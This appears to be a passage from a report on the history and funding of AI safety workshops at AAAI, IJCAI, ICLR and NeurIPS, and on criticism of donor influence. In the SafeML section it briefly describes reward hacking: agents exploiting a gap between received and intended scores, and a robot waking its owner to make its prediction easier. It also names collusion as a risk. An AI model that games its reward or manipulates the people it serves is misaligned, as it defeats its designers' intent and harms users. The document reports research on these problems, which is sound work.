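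José Hernández-Orallo is the 2018 grantee in all four AAAI and IJCAI rows. Six months before the first SafeAI workshop, FLI announced his $220,000 grant for research on how to measure the generality of an AI system. The grant could have paid for some of his time as an organizer, but there is no public evidence that it did. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019), from the IJCAI workshop, lists FLI's Richard Mallah as an editor. CSER sponsored that workshop.

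Mallah joined the AAAI team for 2020, and SafeAI's *Organizing Committee* also lists Rossi and Stuart Russell among the paper reviewers. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2021) records that the same eight organizers returned for an online workshop in February 2021. FLI therefore seems to have contributed mainly a volunteer organizer's time to this series, much as it had to the ethics workshops.

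Former grantees were still organizing workshops elsewhere after their grants ended. ICML (2019) lists Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt among the organizers of a workshop on security and privacy, and Adrian Weller as an organizer of one on learning with people in the loop. All three had started the reliability series in 2016. Both later workshops were on subjects that a conference would have accepted without any mention of long-term risk.

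### Near-term and long-term safety at ICLR

FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna helped organize the SafeML workshop at ICLR in 2019. About 100 people came, according to her *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). In it, she thanks the other organizers and the sponsors but doesn't name them. The organizers wanted to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. They divided the subject into specification (defining what a system should do), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system).

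Only 5 of the 35 accepted papers were about long-term safety. Another 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a system. Krakovna explains that half of the near-term submissions were on that topic. The organizers could choose the theme and the speakers, but the mix of papers depended mostly on what researchers were already working on.

One of the five long-term papers continued work from a 2015 grant, so the grant money had some effect on the content of a workshop held after it was due to run out. In that paper, Ryan Carey tested the quantilizer, Jessica Taylor's design for an agent that picks at random from the better actions a person might take. Carey altered three standard test environments, including a pinball video game, so that the score the agent received differed from the score its designers wanted. An ordinary learning agent tends to exploit the difference,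 and an agent that only imitates people cannot do much better than they do. The quantilizer did better than both on the score the designers wanted in all three environments.

David Krueger and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a system makes its task easier by changing the world. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, which makes the prediction easier.

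Panelists thought that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also connected adversarial examples to value alignment, since a system that games its reward has in effect found an input that fools the reward function. But they warned that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for long-term ones. A growing number of safety workshops therefore does not guarantee progress on the risks that worried FLI's founders.

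### Cooperative AI at NeurIPS

The Cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS in December 2020 covered how machines can help people and other machines work together, and the dangers of such skills, including collusion. Conitzer and Dafoe were among the organizers, as was Dario Amodei, who had helped choose the 2015 winners. Cooperative AI names three sponsors, none of which is FLI.

Three of the four prize-winning papers still had a current or former FLI grantee among their authors. One, co-authored by Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, was about how several agents can coordinate without a central plan, which was also the subject of his 2018 grant. By this time, though, DeepMind and others were willing to sponsor a workshop on AI safety.

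### Meetings beside the conferences

Since 2023, some of the best-known safety meetings have taken place alongside the big conferences instead of on their programs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, runs a series called the Alignment Workshop. Its *Past Events* page describes the first, in San Francisco in February 2023, as a meeting of 80 leading machine learning researchers. Later ones coincided with NeurIPS in New Orleans in 2023, ICML in Vienna in 2024, ICLR in Singapore in 2025 and NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025. FAR.AI planned two more for 2026, in London in March and Seoul in July.

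Meeting beside a conference lets FAR.AI reach people who have already made the trip, without competing for one of the conference's workshop slots. But someone other than the conference has to pay for the room, and FAR.AI does not say who does. *Grantmaking*, a page on FAR.AI's site, credits a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy for the research grants FAR.AI gives to others, but this does not establish that Open Philanthropy also pays for the workshops.

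Donors sometimes pay for single workshops. Open Philanthropy gave $21,060 for one on using AI to improve how people reason and form beliefs, and Evans was on its organizing committee. That grant was less than a third of what FLI gave for Moshe Vardi's one-day summit.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the safety workshops at recent NeurIPS, ICML or AAAI conferences, and any count would depend heavily on the definition of safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They object to the common habit of reserving the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, because it treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. All 35 SafeML papers were about safety under their definition, but only five were under the narrow one. A count of workshops could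 easily vary as much.

### What the later growth can show

The workshops grew after the 2015 grants were spent, so that money cannot have been all that kept them going. The growth does not show whether the grants helped to start them. It would be expected if the grants had made no difference, but also if they had worked very well, since a donor who wants to build a new field hopes that others will take over the costs.

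The change in sponsors fits both explanations too. Google and Amazon may have sponsored AIES because earlier workshops had made the subject respectable, or because their own products were attracting public criticism. The fairness workshops grew in a similar way, which makes the second explanation at least plausible.

The most useful evidence comes from the first few years after the grants, because interest in language models was so strong after 2022 that later growth is almost no evidence of a 2015 program's effect. By 2021, submissions to AIES were 72 percent higher than in 2018, and the SafeAI organizers had held three workshops without a 2015 grantee on their team. This suggests that the field no longer depended on the original recipients. However, the 2018 grants and other donors were replacing some of the money during those years.

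### Do donors decide what counts as AI safety?

The field's reliance on donors has also drawn criticism. In research described by CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning the shared habits and values by which its members decide what they know. They argued that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk had formed a single community, which sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Its members' moral convictions are closely tied to their claims about AI, and many now work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so outsiders need to understand the community to judge its claims.

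Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar case. It reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. That is about 30 times the total of the 2015 awards. Many funders and researchers also know each other socially, so a few ideas can come to dominate. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some language researchers complained that newcomers to the subject ignored academic conferences and reinvented existing methods.

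This criticism applies less to the 2015 grants and the conference workshops than to what came later. By Open Philanthropy's count, only eight of the 37 awards went to people and groups in the effective altruism community. A donor also has far less control over a workshop at AAAI or ICML than over a private meeting held alongside the conference. The workshop has to satisfy chairs the donor did not choose, and an open call for papers lets in people who disagree, as Toby Walsh did in Phoenix.

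Defenders of the current arrangement mostly point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow given how quickly AI is changing. Peer review in machine learning also has serious problems, including reviewers who use ChatGPT to do their reviews. And US government agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so much of it might not exist without donors. These are good reasons for having the money and for publishing quickly, but they do not address the worry that a close group will miss mistakes an outsider would catch.

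The main donor has paid for some outside criticism. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for arguments that could change its views on AI risk and received 135 entries. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 to study how experts and forecasters judge existential risks. The donor, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the article on insularity anyway. But the donor chose which critics to reward, and Ahmed's team had listed prize competitions among the ways the community maintains itself.

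Company funding creates a different conflict of interest. IBM sponsors AIES, and an IBM researcher co-chaired the 2025 conference, which included papers on the power of technology companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's reviewers cared more about how a paper would look than about its rigor, and that this affected which projects people took on. Public funding would avoid both problems, but the National Science Foundation is the only government body among the known sponsors of these conferences and workshops.
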